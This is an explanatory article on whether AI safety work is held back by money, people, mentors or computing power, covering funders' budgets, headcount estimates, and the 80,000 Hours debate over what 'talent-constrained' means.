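# Is AI safety short of money, people, mentors or computing power?

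## What does AI safety work need, and who pays for it?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Most of it focuses on systems more capable than today's. Its central technical problem is alignment, which means building systems that reliably do what their designers and users intend. The field also covers the misuse of AI by criminals and states, the theft of powerful models, and the gradual loss of human control over important decisions. For about a decade, people in the field have disagreed about what holds their work back. Some blame a lack of money, while others blame a lack of skilled people, mentors to train them, or computing power for experiments. The field's bottleneck, or binding constraint, is whichever of these inputs would increase its output most per dollar spent on adding more, given current levels of the others.

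AI safety work falls roughly into four kinds. Technical researchers test models for dangerous abilities, try to understand their internal workings (interpretability), and design ways to use a model safely even when nobody can be sure of its aims (control). Policy workers draft laws and standards, and advise and lobby governments. Security specialists protect the files that make up a trained model from theft and, increasingly, protect other systems from attacks that AI makes easier. Field-builders recruit and train newcomers, often through months-long fellowships in which participants do research or policy work under a mentor.

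People define AI safety differently. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company OpenAI, counts independent testing, industry standards and basic research on preventing failures as "AI model safety". It also runs a wider programme called AI resilience, which covers pandemics, cyberattacks and the effects of AI on young people. A grant for air filters might count as AI safety money if the wider programme is included, but not otherwise.

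AI companies, nonprofits, universities and government bodies all do AI safety work. Stephen McAleese, who has twice tried to estimate the size of the field, listed its technical organisations in September 2025. Among the largest were the UK government's AI Security Institute, with about 50 technical staff, the AI company Anthropic, with 40, the nonprofit METR (which measures what models can do), with 31, and Google DeepMind, with 30. University groups were mostly smaller, often a professor with five or ten students and postdocs. Some organisations also work inside others. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other outside organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring in a secure environment on site.

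Much of AI safety's early money came from effective altruism, as did the argument about what the field lacks. Members of this movement, which dates from around 2010, try to work out how money or working time can do the most good, and then act on the answer. Because the movement advises both donors and job-seekers, it had to tell people whether it needed their money or their work more.

### Inputs

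AI safety work needs researchers, but they seldom work alone. A newcomer needs a mentor with enough experience to recognise an unpromising line of research before six months have gone into it. Larger teams also need research managers, who support and supervise researchers without necessarily leading the research. Operations staff handle contracts, payroll, hiring and office space, work that researchers in a growing organisation would otherwise soon have to do themselves.

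Experiments on modern models need compute, the processing power that researchers usually get by renting chips or paying for access to a company's model. The amount needed depends heavily on the research. In the early 2020s, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for mathematical theory, spent 1.6 times its wage bill in total, according to its tax returns. At Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs experiments on language models, the ratio was 3.3. Compute probably explains part of that gap, though total spending also includes offices, travel, events and employment taxes.

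Safety work also needs research ideas, which are harder to count. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the chief executive recalls that when it made its first grants in the field, around 2015, there was a shortage of "strategic clarity" as well as of talent: few people knew what a useful project would look like. The chief executive writes that by early 2025, more capable models had made experimental safety work easier, and the funder's technical team named funding and talent as main bottlenecks, but no longer a lack of useful research approaches.

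Unlike the other needs, money is useful only for what it buys, and it buys some things much faster than others. A grant can pay for rented chips within days. It can fund a higher salary offer almost as fast, although nonprofits bid against AI companies where, according to Coefficient Giving, some of the people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety. But a researcher with ten years' experience takes a decade to develop, so a grant can provide one sooner only by hiring from another organization. The law also limits how much lobbying an ordinary American charity may do, so groups that mainly lobby need donations that donors cannot deduct from their taxes. Some people in the field argue that research nonprofits now have plenty of money while advocacy groups remain poor. If so, whether AI safety is short of money depends on which part of the field is meant.

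### Funders

Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Other published totals measure different things. The $157 million it reports for 2025, up from $46 million in 2024, covers only its technical safety team, and the "over $1 billion" it gave away in 2025 covers every cause it supports, from malaria to farm animals.

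The other funders are much smaller, or new. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Schmidt Sciences distributes money from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt. Some figures in the table are estimates based on public statements, and the 2026 figures are plans and projections.

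| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60 million | about $350 million, at the pace of the first half-year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $35 million | $20–40 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | about $30 million | about $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | about $10 million | about $20 million |
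| OpenAI Foundation | little or none | at least $130 million for AI resilience, only part of it for model safety |

Several smaller funds give $10 million a year or less but matter to individuals and very new projects, including the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund. The total from all funders is roughly $500 million for 2025 and more than $1.5 billion for 2026, with some double counting because large funders give to small ones. Coefficient Giving provided about 70% of the money in 2025, so a project that its staff disliked, or that it could not support for reasons of its own, had few other funders to turn to despite the large total.

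These totals count commitments, which grantees spend over several years, so spending in 2026 will probably fall well short of the headline figure. Coefficient Giving promised Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, $68 million over three. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

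The OpenAI Foundation could in time outgrow all the other funders. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values the foundation's holdings at the end of 2025 at $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. That year it gave away about $41 million, or about 0.025% of the total. Giving has since picked up. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same tax filing, puts the foundation's new commitments at $1 billion in eight months, with several hundred million already paid out. Most of this will not go to AI safety in the narrow sense. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience programme, explains that the foundation intends to put $25 billion into resilience and medical research together "in the years ahead", and that model safety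 is one of four areas within resilience. The value of the foundation's shares also depends on a single company and could fall a long way before the money is spent.

Governments and AI companies also pay for a good deal of work that is not included in these figures. Companies do not usually publish what they spend on safety. Governments run their own institutes and make grants. Gend's *OpenAI Funds Research* describes one grant scheme, the Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute created to support independent research with grants of up to £1 million. OpenAI promised the project $7.5 million in February 2026.

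More money may be on the way. Luke Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker at Coefficient Giving who posts as lukeprog, wrote in May 2026 that dozens of philanthropists hope to give away tens of billions of dollars. In the same post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), he doubts that the field has enough grantmakers, who find, investigate and recommend grants on donors' behalf, to direct that money. The field has been promised large sums before, but lost them when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

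### Headcount

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety workers. The figure most people used in 2026, about 1,400 full-time workers, is a projection from McAleese's count of September 2025, which nobody has yet updated. McAleese listed every organisation a search turned up, visited their websites, and estimated how many full-time staff each had working on safety. The total was about 1,100, with 620 people at 68 active technical organisations and 489 at 45 organisations working on policy, governance and advocacy. A similar count in 2022 found 400. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* puts the combined growth rate at 25 per cent a year, and one more year at that rate brings 1,100 to just under 1,400.

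McAleese's estimate is probably too low. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, speaking personally, said that McAleese undercounted staff at AI companies and missed academics whose research bears on safety but isn't labelled as safety work. The company figures do look low against a separate count. In March 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson estimated the safety staff of leading AI companies in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). The news digest Mentat gives Olson's total as about 373 people at four companies, or 3.4 per cent of a workforce of more than 11,000. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, where McAleese had counted 25.

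Part of that eightfold gap must come from definitions. Olson counted "safety-oriented roles" and wrote about factual errors and harm to users' mental health as well as the dangers of future systems, whereas McAleese looked for work on advanced AI. Someone who stops a chatbot from giving bad medical advice plausibly belongs in Olson's count but not McAleese's. Even so, 25 seems low for OpenAI. Replacing McAleese's company total of about 110 with Olson's would raise the 2026 figure to roughly 1,650.

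McAleese's list counts too few people in some places and too many in others. It includes few Chinese groups. It puts the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group, at 10 people, but a researcher there counted about 18 technical staff. It lists a Cambridge centre with 25 staff, but someone there thought that only about a quarter of the centre's work concerned the risks in question. Apart Research appears twice in the technical table, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. These errors partly cancel out and do not change the total much. The treatment of universities matters more, because many academics spend part of their time on robustness, interpretability or AI law and would not describe themselves as AI safety researchers. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, whose estimate the EA Crux Project reports, arrives at "several thousand people" working on major AI risks when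 company staff and academics are included.

Perhaps 1,500 to 2,000 people work full-time at organisations or in teams devoted to AI safety, or several thousand on a generous definition. The narrower number is usually the relevant one for arguments about bottlenecks, because it comes closer to the number of people whom philanthropists pay and who could train others.

### What depends on the answer

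Someone with a good salary and no background in the field can help by donating or by retraining. If money is the bottleneck, keeping the job and giving away part of the salary may well do more than a career change. If the bottleneck is researchers, much larger donations are already waiting to be spent, and the person should consider becoming a researcher, provided that somebody has time to teach them. An experienced researcher can either do more research or give up some of it to mentor three or four juniors. Somebody who has run a company might do the most good by founding an organisation, or by managing one that a scientist now runs out of duty.

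Mistakes about what the field needs are harder to undo for people changing careers than for donors. A donor can redirect the next gift, but someone who has spent two years retraining for a job that does not exist cannot recover that time.

Funders also have to choose what to pay for, and their own statements do not settle the question. Coefficient Giving wrote in its 2026 update that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them. A few months earlier, its chief executive had written that funding still fell well short of the opportunities across all its causes. These statements can both be true, since the first covers two fields and the second covers a dozen. A funder that believed only the first would spend on fellowships and higher salaries, while one that believed only the second would look for more donors. Either funder could also misjudge which people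 are missing. If the field is short of mentors, paying for more fellowship places will leave more newcomers waiting for one.

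## Why was AI safety said to lack people rather than money in the late 2010s?

In November 2015 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in its article *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* that most of effective altruism's causes, including AI safety, now needed skilled people more than donations. The movement had begun with donors. Its best-known organisation, GiveWell, recommends charities, and its most distinctive career advice was to "earn to give", which meant taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. Todd argued that the movement had put too much weight on this advice.

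Todd defined a cause as short of a certain kind of worker if adding one, on a salary, would produce much more progress than donating the same amount. He accepted that money always buys some extra work, but thought it does so slowly and expensively where people are scarce.

Todd thought several causes already had more money on offer than good applicants for it. The missing skills took years to learn, and he expected funding to grow soon. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was giving away tens of millions of dollars a year but might eventually give as much as $8 billion in total. Todd calculated that $8 billion would earn $400 million a year at a 5% return, and that spending down the fund over 40 years would add another $200 million a year. He also expected donations from people earning to give to rise about tenfold within a couple of years, since many of them had only just started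 their careers. He knew of nothing that would increase the number of researchers and managers as quickly.

In a footnote, Todd concluded that only people who already care about the dangers of AI are worth hiring to study them, even if others are just as talented. The questions are vague, and nobody can easily tell from day to day whether the work is going well. If a donor pays ordinary computer scientists who don't much care about the dangers, they may also struggle to guess which lines of work the donor would value. Once donors have hired everyone who does care, further money buys little. A charity that hands out malaria nets does not have this problem, because a donor can check what happened to the nets.

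Todd made exceptions for cash transfers to very poor people, which could absorb huge sums, and for vegan advocacy charities, which had plenty of willing volunteers but could not afford to employ them. He also conceded that advice about money is useful to more people, because anyone can help fill a funding gap but only a few readers can become experts in foreign policy.

### The evidence from AI safety

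The essay covers AI safety in one paragraph. Elon Musk had donated $10 million for safety research through the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit. Open Philanthropy had added about $1 million, which Todd said was its estimate of how much the remaining good proposals needed. Two academic centres, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, had raised large grants but might not find talented researchers for all their posts. Todd knew of other funders, some of them billionaires, who wanted to pay for safety research but thought too few people could do it.

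According to Open Philanthropy's own account of the Musk round, the institute planned to hand out about $6 million and received nearly 300 applications. After reading them, Open Philanthropy concluded that $6 million would not cover the good ones, and it contributed $1,186,000 so that the review panel could fund every proposal it ranked among the strongest. The institute announced 37 winning teams and about $7 million in July 2015, as Kumar reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015). So in the one open competition the field had held, the planned budget was too small to fund all the good proposals. The gap was small, however, and one funder closed it within a few months. Open Philanthropy also found far fewer very strong proposals than the institute had led it to expect, which supports Todd.

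A shortage of money may have partly caused the shortage of strong applicants. The organisers told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 stood a better chance. Open Philanthropy suspected that some strong groups at leading institutions stayed away partly because the grants were too small to justify the paperwork.

The follow-up is better evidence of what extra money could buy. In Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), staff estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off before the top-up. Judging by first-year reports, six of those eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected, so the last million dollars had apparently paid for respectable work. But staff had also grown more worried about applicants who described their existing research as safety research and then carried on as before,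 which is the problem Todd predicts in his footnote.

His remark about the two academic centres is weaker evidence, because he was predicting that they might struggle to fill posts before they had tried. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes a £1 million grant that the centres won in the Musk round, so the examples may also overlap. Meanwhile, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had just doubled its research team and was not actively looking for more researchers for the next six months.

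Todd also mentioned funders who held back because they doubted that anyone could make any progress on the subject. They wanted to see that progress was possible before they paid for more researchers. This fits the shortage of "strategic clarity" that Coefficient Giving later recalled.

His forecast about funding soon began to come true. In 2016 Open Philanthropy made its largest grant in the field until then, giving $5.5 million towards the launch of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*.

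### Asking the leaders

Todd had proposed testing whether a cause lacked people or money by asking its leaders how they would trade extra funding against potential hires. 80,000 Hours first did this in August 2016, when it polled 16 organisations, and reported the results in *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017). Two more ambitious surveys followed, and most respondents answered at or around an annual leaders' meeting in Oakland, California. 80,000 Hours published the results in *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) and *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018).

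| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 38 | 37 |
| Response rate | 86% | about two-thirds |
| How far talent limits the organisation (average, 0–4) | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| How far funding limits it (average, 0–4) | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Value of a typical recent junior hire (median) | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Value of a typical recent senior hire (median) | $1 million | $3 million |

The dollar figures attracted most of the attention. In 2018 the survey asked leaders to think of a typical recent hire and name the sum they would need "to make you indifferent about that person having to stop working" for them or anyone else for three years. 80,000 Hours summarised the answers by saying that organisations would give up several hundred thousand dollars to have the right person in a junior role three years earlier, and over a million for a senior role. That summary better fits the 2017 question,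 which asked about a hire not being available until three years later. The 2018 question was about losing someone already trained and at work, which is probably worse for the organisation than waiting for a hire.

The answers varied enormously. In 2018, a tenth of respondents valued a senior hire at $380,000 or less, and a tenth at $20 million or more. Nine of the 27 who answered would have turned down $10 million. The tripling of the median value for senior hires between the two years may not mean anything, because the answers were so few and so varied, and especially because the question's wording had changed.

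Another question in 2017 produced a much narrower gap. Leaders estimated how much more good their organisation would do over three years if its funding doubled, and if its quality-adjusted pool of applicants doubled. The average answers were 36% for funding and 48% for applicants, or 28% and 49% when 80,000 Hours gave larger organisations more weight. Both sets of averages still favour people, but identifying a bottleneck also requires knowing what each doubling would cost, which nobody asked the leaders to estimate.

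"Talent" also covered many kinds of worker. In 2018, leaders most often wanted operations and management skills for their own organisations, with 20 votes each, followed by general research skills, with 19. Machine learning and AI expertise received 11 votes, but 19 when leaders considered the needs of the whole movement. The survey's most direct evidence on AI safety came from 18 people who estimated what Open Philanthropy should pay to add one person able to get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their median estimate was $2.5 million, though 80,000 Hours warned that the figure depended heavily on what respondents thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money.

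### The puzzle of the rejected applicants

Readers of *Survey of EA org leaders about what skills and experience* (80000_Hours, 2018) on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the results did not match job-seekers' experience. If a junior employee was worth half a million dollars, why did organisations hire so slowly and reject people who seemed able to do the work? One commenter called this the "EA talent paradox".

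A commenter who hired for Rethink Priorities, a research group, said it had more strong applicants than it could take on. The group was limited by money and management time, so giving up hundreds of thousands of dollars for a good hire made no sense there. Jon Behar reported much the same from The Life You Can Save, a charity that encourages giving to the world's poor. Neither organisation worked mainly on AI, so their experience does not refute the claim about AI safety, but it does make the average across the movement hard to interpret.

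Another commenter argued that the value of an extra applicant depends on what happens to the runner-up. Suppose one applicant would produce $500,000 of value a year and the next best $400,000. Hiring the better one gains the organisation $100,000 a year, but the world could gain nearly $500,000 if the runner-up finds equally useful work elsewhere. People in the movement had generally assumed that the runner-up would find such work. By late 2018 the commenter had come to doubt this, and thought the runner-up would more likely than not be unemployed for a long period or stay in an ordinary job and donate modestly. In that case, one more good applicant for a junior post was worth much closer to $100,000 a year.

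80,000 Hours replied on 12 October 2018 in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (80000_Hours, 2018). It mainly argued that leaders had put a value on someone who had already proved good at the job. The organisation had found that person, trained them and learned to trust them, and could not recover that effort. Hiring someone else would take the same work again, mostly from senior staff, and might still fail. An organisation could therefore be desperate to keep its most recent recruit and still reasonably decide not to look for another.

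The reply gave several other reasons to hire cautiously. Most of these organisations had fewer than 30 staff, and one that limits its growth can fill only a few places each year, so it looks for the best person for each and turns away many who would have been good enough. One bad hire can undo the work of several good ones. New staff may also need long supervision before anyone trusts them with important tasks. 80000_Hours also disputed that hiring was especially slow, since the organisations had taken on about 30 to 50 people in the previous year.

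The difference between past and future hires explains the slow hiring well, but critics replied that it also makes the dollar figures much less useful. One, who had recruited for an employer outside the movement, pointed out that someone choosing between a job at one of these organisations and earning to give needs to know the value of the next hire. Anything that makes hiring more expensive lowers that value, which strengthens the case for staying in a well-paid job and donating.

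80,000 Hours replied that donations have the same drawback if an organisation spends them on new staff. The critic answered that if there was a limit to how fast organisations could grow, they would probably spend extra money on things other than new staff, such as higher salaries, advertising or grants to other groups.

Todd then offered a simple model in which an organisation spends $1 million a year and produces $10 million of value. A new hire who adds $1 million raises its output by 10%, but its managers may have something better to do than recruit. The critic accepted the model and drew the opposite conclusion. If recruiting and managing the new person takes time that managers could have used to produce $950,000 of value elsewhere, the hire adds only $50,000. If managers already divide their time well between hiring and everything else, their last hire should add roughly nothing beyond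 what that time would otherwise have produced. Todd objected that counting all opportunity costs makes every action except the best one look worthless. But the critic was counting only the managers' time, which someone earning to give does not use.

The remaining disagreement was about how much to deduct for the time staff spend recruiting and supervising a new hire. Todd estimated that recruiting takes roughly a month of a senior person's time, worth perhaps five months of a junior's. Spread over three years, this reduces the value of a junior hire by about 14%, which lowers the 2018 median from $450,000 to about $390,000. That would still be a large sum on top of the salary. Todd deducted nothing for later supervision because he assumed that leaders had already allowed for it, but they may well not have. The 2018 write-up acknowledges that 80,000 Hours had not asked them to consider what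 else their staff could do with the time, and that this inflated the numbers.

### How much weight the figures can bear

In May 2019, 80,000 Hours revisited the dispute in *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* and largely stopped treating the estimates as precise. It had the impression that most respondents had answered after "just a couple of minutes of reflection". It thought mistakes had probably raised the estimates, and it advised readers not to rely on them in career decisions.

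One of its examples shows how an organisation can value one applicant highly and have little use for another who is nearly as good. Suppose each hire takes up $100,000 of management time a year. An employee who produces $150,000 of value then adds a net $50,000, one who produces $110,000 adds $10,000, and one who produces $100,000 adds nothing. The first produces about a third more than the second but is worth five times as much to the organisation. The numbers are invented, but the pattern should appear wherever supervision is expensive.

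The same post raises a more basic difficulty. The survey measured staff in donations, so the answers depend on how much an organisation values a donation as well as on how much it values the employee:

dollar figure = value of the employee's three years of work ÷ value of one more donated dollar

An organisation that can raise money whenever it likes gains little from an extra donation, so it will put a very high dollar value on even a moderately useful employee. Leaders would have given lower figures if they had imagined passing the money on to a poorer organisation, but 80,000 Hours doubted that many had thought of this. The ambiguity barely affects whether we should conclude that these organisations were short of money or people, since easy fundraising is itself a sign that money was not the limit. But it matters a great deal to someone choosing between taking a job and donating, because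 a donor can give to another organisation.

The surveys also left out the people most likely to complain about a lack of money. 80,000 Hours approached organisations that already had full-time staff, and therefore funders, so someone with a good idea and no grant would not normally appear in the sample. The 2017 results suggest that such people might have put more weight on money. 80,000 Hours found that the organisations most eager for money now rather than later were young projects at risk of running out. It also estimated that donors who earned to give were only just covering the movement's large existing support organisations, which suggested that little money was available for new ones.

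Few respondents worked on AI safety. Of the 37 people in 2018, five worked at organisations concerned mainly with AI: AI Impacts, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, DeepMind, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and OpenAI. Another three came from the Oxford and Cambridge centres, which studied AI among other risks. Four came from Open Philanthropy and three from 80,000 Hours, which had argued since 2015 that talent was short. Some respondents may have read the previous year's figures before giving their own. Polls of this kind have stayed small. *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* (Moss and Sleegers, 2025) reports 25 respondents at a later leaders' meeting, and only seven more from an attempt to include other organisations.

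Leaders of established, funded organisations found good staff harder to get than money, and nothing in the dispute overturned that ranking. They gave the same answer in both years, whether the question was about a rating, a doubling or a sum of money. Many of the same people answered each time, so their consistency is weaker confirmation than it seems. The dollar figures are too high by an unknown amount and should not have guided anyone's choice of career.

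The surveys are also vague about which people were missing. One commenter in the October 2018 discussion suggested that "talent" covered two different labour markets. In this account, organisations concerned with the long-term future would take almost anyone who could lead a research group or run operations without much supervision, but had far more able applicants for junior posts than they could manage.

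In July 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours sent a new questionnaire to 56 leaders, of whom 33 replied. Their ratings of how much talent and funding held them back had hardly changed since 2018. But when they could name other constraints in their own words, they most often mentioned too little capacity to manage and train new staff. One wrote that their organisation could hire more researchers if it could supervise them better.

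## What can "talent-constrained" mean?

An organisation that cannot supervise all its good applicants has a different problem from one that has no good applicants. In the late 2010s, people in effective altruism called both talent-constrained, and used the phrase in at least two other ways.

Todd's 2015 definition compared the progress from one more paid worker with the progress from donating that worker's salary. 80,000 Hours restated this for economists in terms of elasticities, which compare percentage changes. In those terms, a talent constraint means that output would rise much more with extra workers of that kind than with the money needed to hire them at market rates. If $100,000 is reliably enough to hire someone as good as the latest applicant, there is no shortage in this sense.

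Three years later, in *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, 80,000 Hours gave a definition that it and other organisations "sometimes use". An organisation is talent-constrained if someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically help it more by taking the job than by earning to give. This definition suits a careers adviser because it compares two things a reader could do. But the answer depends on how much the reader could earn elsewhere, and 80,000 Hours conceded that the definition works less well for organisations whose best potential hires would never have made much money. For example, a group that employs philosophers will nearly always count as talent-constrained, since few philosophers could donate much.

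Most people probably take "talent-constrained" to mean that there are too few qualified applicants. Effective Altruism Concepts, an online glossary, illustrates this with two imaginary organisations of ten staff each. The first has $5 million a year and has spent a year trying to hire without finding anybody suitable. The second has less than $1 million and cannot pay the suitable people who have approached it. The glossary counts only the first as more short of talent than of money.

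The phrase also came to cover organisations that had money and good applicants but no capacity to take on more staff. 80,000 Hours described this situation in October 2018 to explain why organisations that reported a shortage of talent were not necessarily about to hire many people.

### One organisation, four answers

Suppose a nonprofit that tests AI models has ten staff and $3 million in the bank that it doesn't know how to spend. Its managers can supervise one more junior researcher this year. They advertise the job at a salary of $100,000. Of the 300 people who apply, 15 do well in a trial. The managers have also spent a year looking for someone to lead a second team, at a salary of $150,000, and have found nobody they trust to do it. A new team leader could supervise four juniors.

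| Is the nonprofit talent-constrained if the phrase means that... | Junior researchers | Team leaders |
|---|---|---|
| one more worker adds much more than the salary would? | No | Yes |
| someone who could have the job should take it rather than donate? | Yes | Yes |
| too few qualified people apply? | No | Yes |
| good people apply but the organisation has no room? | Yes | No |

Once the nonprofit has filled its junior post, another junior would add very little because nobody could supervise them. Another $100,000 would also add very little because it would go unused, like the $3 million. So on Todd's definition the nonprofit is not short of juniors. Yet the junior who gets the offer should accept it, even if the runner-up is almost as good, because a small improvement in the work is worth more than a donation that nobody can use. A team leader would let the nonprofit hire four of the 14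 juniors it has just turned away.

The nonprofit's director could therefore say in a survey that talent is the main thing holding it back, and a rejected junior could call that absurd. Both would have a point. The answers can also change even if the applicants stay the same. Suppose the nonprofit loses its $3 million, and the junior with the offer could instead earn enough in finance to give $300,000 a year. That would pay for three researchers already on the staff, so donating might well do more good than taking the job.

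The wording of the 2019 survey of effective altruism leaders was meant to settle what the term meant. Respondents were to give the lowest rating for talent constraint if they could hire many outstanding people but lacked the room or the money. That rules out the last row of the table. But respondents could still give only one rating, and the hypothetical director would need two.

### Too few people at what salary?

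Before Todd wrote his essay, Vipul Naik's *On the concept of "talent-constrained" organizations* (2014) called an organisation talent-constrained if it would give up an extra sum large enough to hire several people at its current salaries in order to get one outstanding recruit. Naik asked why such an organisation doesn't simply offer that money to the recruit as higher pay.

Naik considered five answers and thought that two of them made the label "talent-constrained" wrong. First, an organisation with little cash might gladly forgo a hypothetical donation but have no money to raise its offer, in which case it is short of cash. Second, an organisation might want people who don't exist, which is wishful thinking, although society might still do well to train more people of that kind. The other three answers were that the best people should be willing to work for little, that very unequal pay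 damages morale, and that managers and donors irrationally dislike high salaries.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that three of the five explanations fitted his experience there. Morale mattered most, then reluctance to pay, then a genuine lack of people. Muehlhauser had repeatedly resisted higher salaries, but in retrospect he thought the board had twice been right to be bolder. The lack of people was partly a failure to recognise them. The institute had hired Muehlhauser without any executive experience and Nate Soares without any research publications, and considered both good hires. Muehlhauser wrote that there were probably others like them, but "I just don't know what they look like."

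One answer to Naik's question is that a sensible employer may leave a post empty even when it values the missing person at far more than the advertised salary. 80,000 Hours gave the example of an organisation with ten equally paid staff that raises salaries by 10% to attract one more person, and gives everyone the rise to be fair. If the old salary was $100,000, the newcomer costs $110,000 and the rises for the other ten cost another $100,000. The organisation pays $210,000 for one recruit, so it would reasonably refuse to hire someone whose work it valued at $200,000.

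Jon Behar's *A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* (2019) includes pay in the definition, calling an organisation talent-constrained only if it cannot fairly easily get the people it needs "despite offering competitive compensation". An employer that pays badly and cannot hire might then be short of money, and Behar thought that funding gaps often caused what looked like talent gaps. It is hard to decide whose pay an employer should compete with. For somebody who could earn $75,000 at another nonprofit and $150,000 in business, Behar suggested offering about $100,000, but he was much less sure what to offer somebody who could earn $1 million. Many AI safety researchers could now earn that much, so an employer could pay more than almost any other charity and still not offer a competitive salary.

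One commenter doubted that higher pay would attract many more applicants, because people who care about the mission may be about as willing to work for 60% of the market rate as for 90%. Behar replied that this was true only of people who could afford the lower pay, and that others had student loans or poorer parents. Neither had figures on how many people were in each group, so Behar proposed asking employers how their salaries compared with the alternatives.

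### Which people, and what else might be missing?

In the October 2018 discussion, a commenter objected to pairing "talent-constrained" with "funding-constrained". The commenter argued that people were calling organisations talent-constrained when those organisations could not use the talent already available, though nobody would call an organisation funding-constrained if it had no use for more funding. The commenter suggested "hiring bottleneck" or "organizational capacity bottleneck" instead. 80000_Hours replied that it was already preparing a post on whether to drop such expressions, and *Think twice* appeared a month later.

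80,000 Hours set out nine misconceptions about talent constraints, and its most important correction was that fields lack specific skills rather than talent in general. For AI, it listed machine learning researchers, especially any who could define a new line of research; people able to run a nonprofit of fewer than 50 staff; researchers who could turn vague questions about strategy into ones that others could study; and people with the expertise and standing to take influential government jobs. All except the strategy researchers also had to understand and care about the long-term issues AI raises. Each extra requirement worsens the shortage by making the right person harder to find, but it also rules out more of the people who hear about the shortage and want to help.

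A talent shortage does not make jobs easy to get. 80,000 Hours estimated that a typical hiring round accepts between 1% and 10% of applicants. An organisation three times as keen to hire would accept between 3% and 30%, and would still reject most applicants. 80,000 Hours had also argued in October that placing a high value on recent recruits does not mean an organisation should make hiring its priority.

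80,000 Hours also argued that an organisation can be short of both money and skills. Extra funding usually makes hiring the more pressing problem, but an organisation with a simple method that needs many expensive specialists and little management could use more money and more applicants at once. Several organisations in the 2018 survey said that they lacked neither. They might have been short of managers, or unsure what to do next. These shortages are all matters of degree, and a donation can still help a field that most needs people.

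To replace the choice between talent and funding, 80,000 Hours proposed eight kinds of bottleneck:

- funding, from donations or fundraising;
- insights, meaning new ideas about how to solve the problem;
- awareness and support, which depend on how many people care about the issue and how influential they are;
- political capital, or the political power available for the issue;
- coordination, or how well existing resources work together;
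- community building, which means finding other people who want to work on the problem;
- logistics and operations, which determine whether programmes can run at scale;
- leadership and management, which turn the available resources into plans and carry them out.

Most items on the list depend on people of some kind, although "talent" is not itself an item. The list is useful because it shows how different those people are. Another gifted researcher may well supply insights, but does not improve coordination and may make it harder.

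Needs also differ between causes. Spartz (2018), in *“EA” doesn’t have a talent gap. Different causes have different gaps*, estimated that AI work needed about 50 more people and very little more money, while work on global poverty needed only about ten more people from the movement but $86 million, the equivalent of 1,720 people each donating $50,000 a year. Spartz was not very confident in the AI figure, and a commenter pointed out that 50 people was a large gap if the whole field employed only about 50. 80,000 Hours agreed that causes had different needs, but explained that by calling the landscape talent-constrained it typically meant that people in the movement could do more good through their work than through donations. This was a claim about careers rather than vacancies.

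The movement's own organisations offer only some of the relevant jobs. 80,000 Hours said that it also had in mind government, universities and companies, which could take on far more people. Someone from 80,000 Hours made a similar point in a 2025 discussion, *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, saying that its recent opening for an adviser may have drawn about 500 applicants, but that its job board listed 715 jobs and only 5,000 to 10,000 people considered themselves effective altruists. These numbers suggest that job-seekers were concentrating on too few employers. They don't show how many of those people could have done the 715 jobs, or how many outsiders had applied for them.

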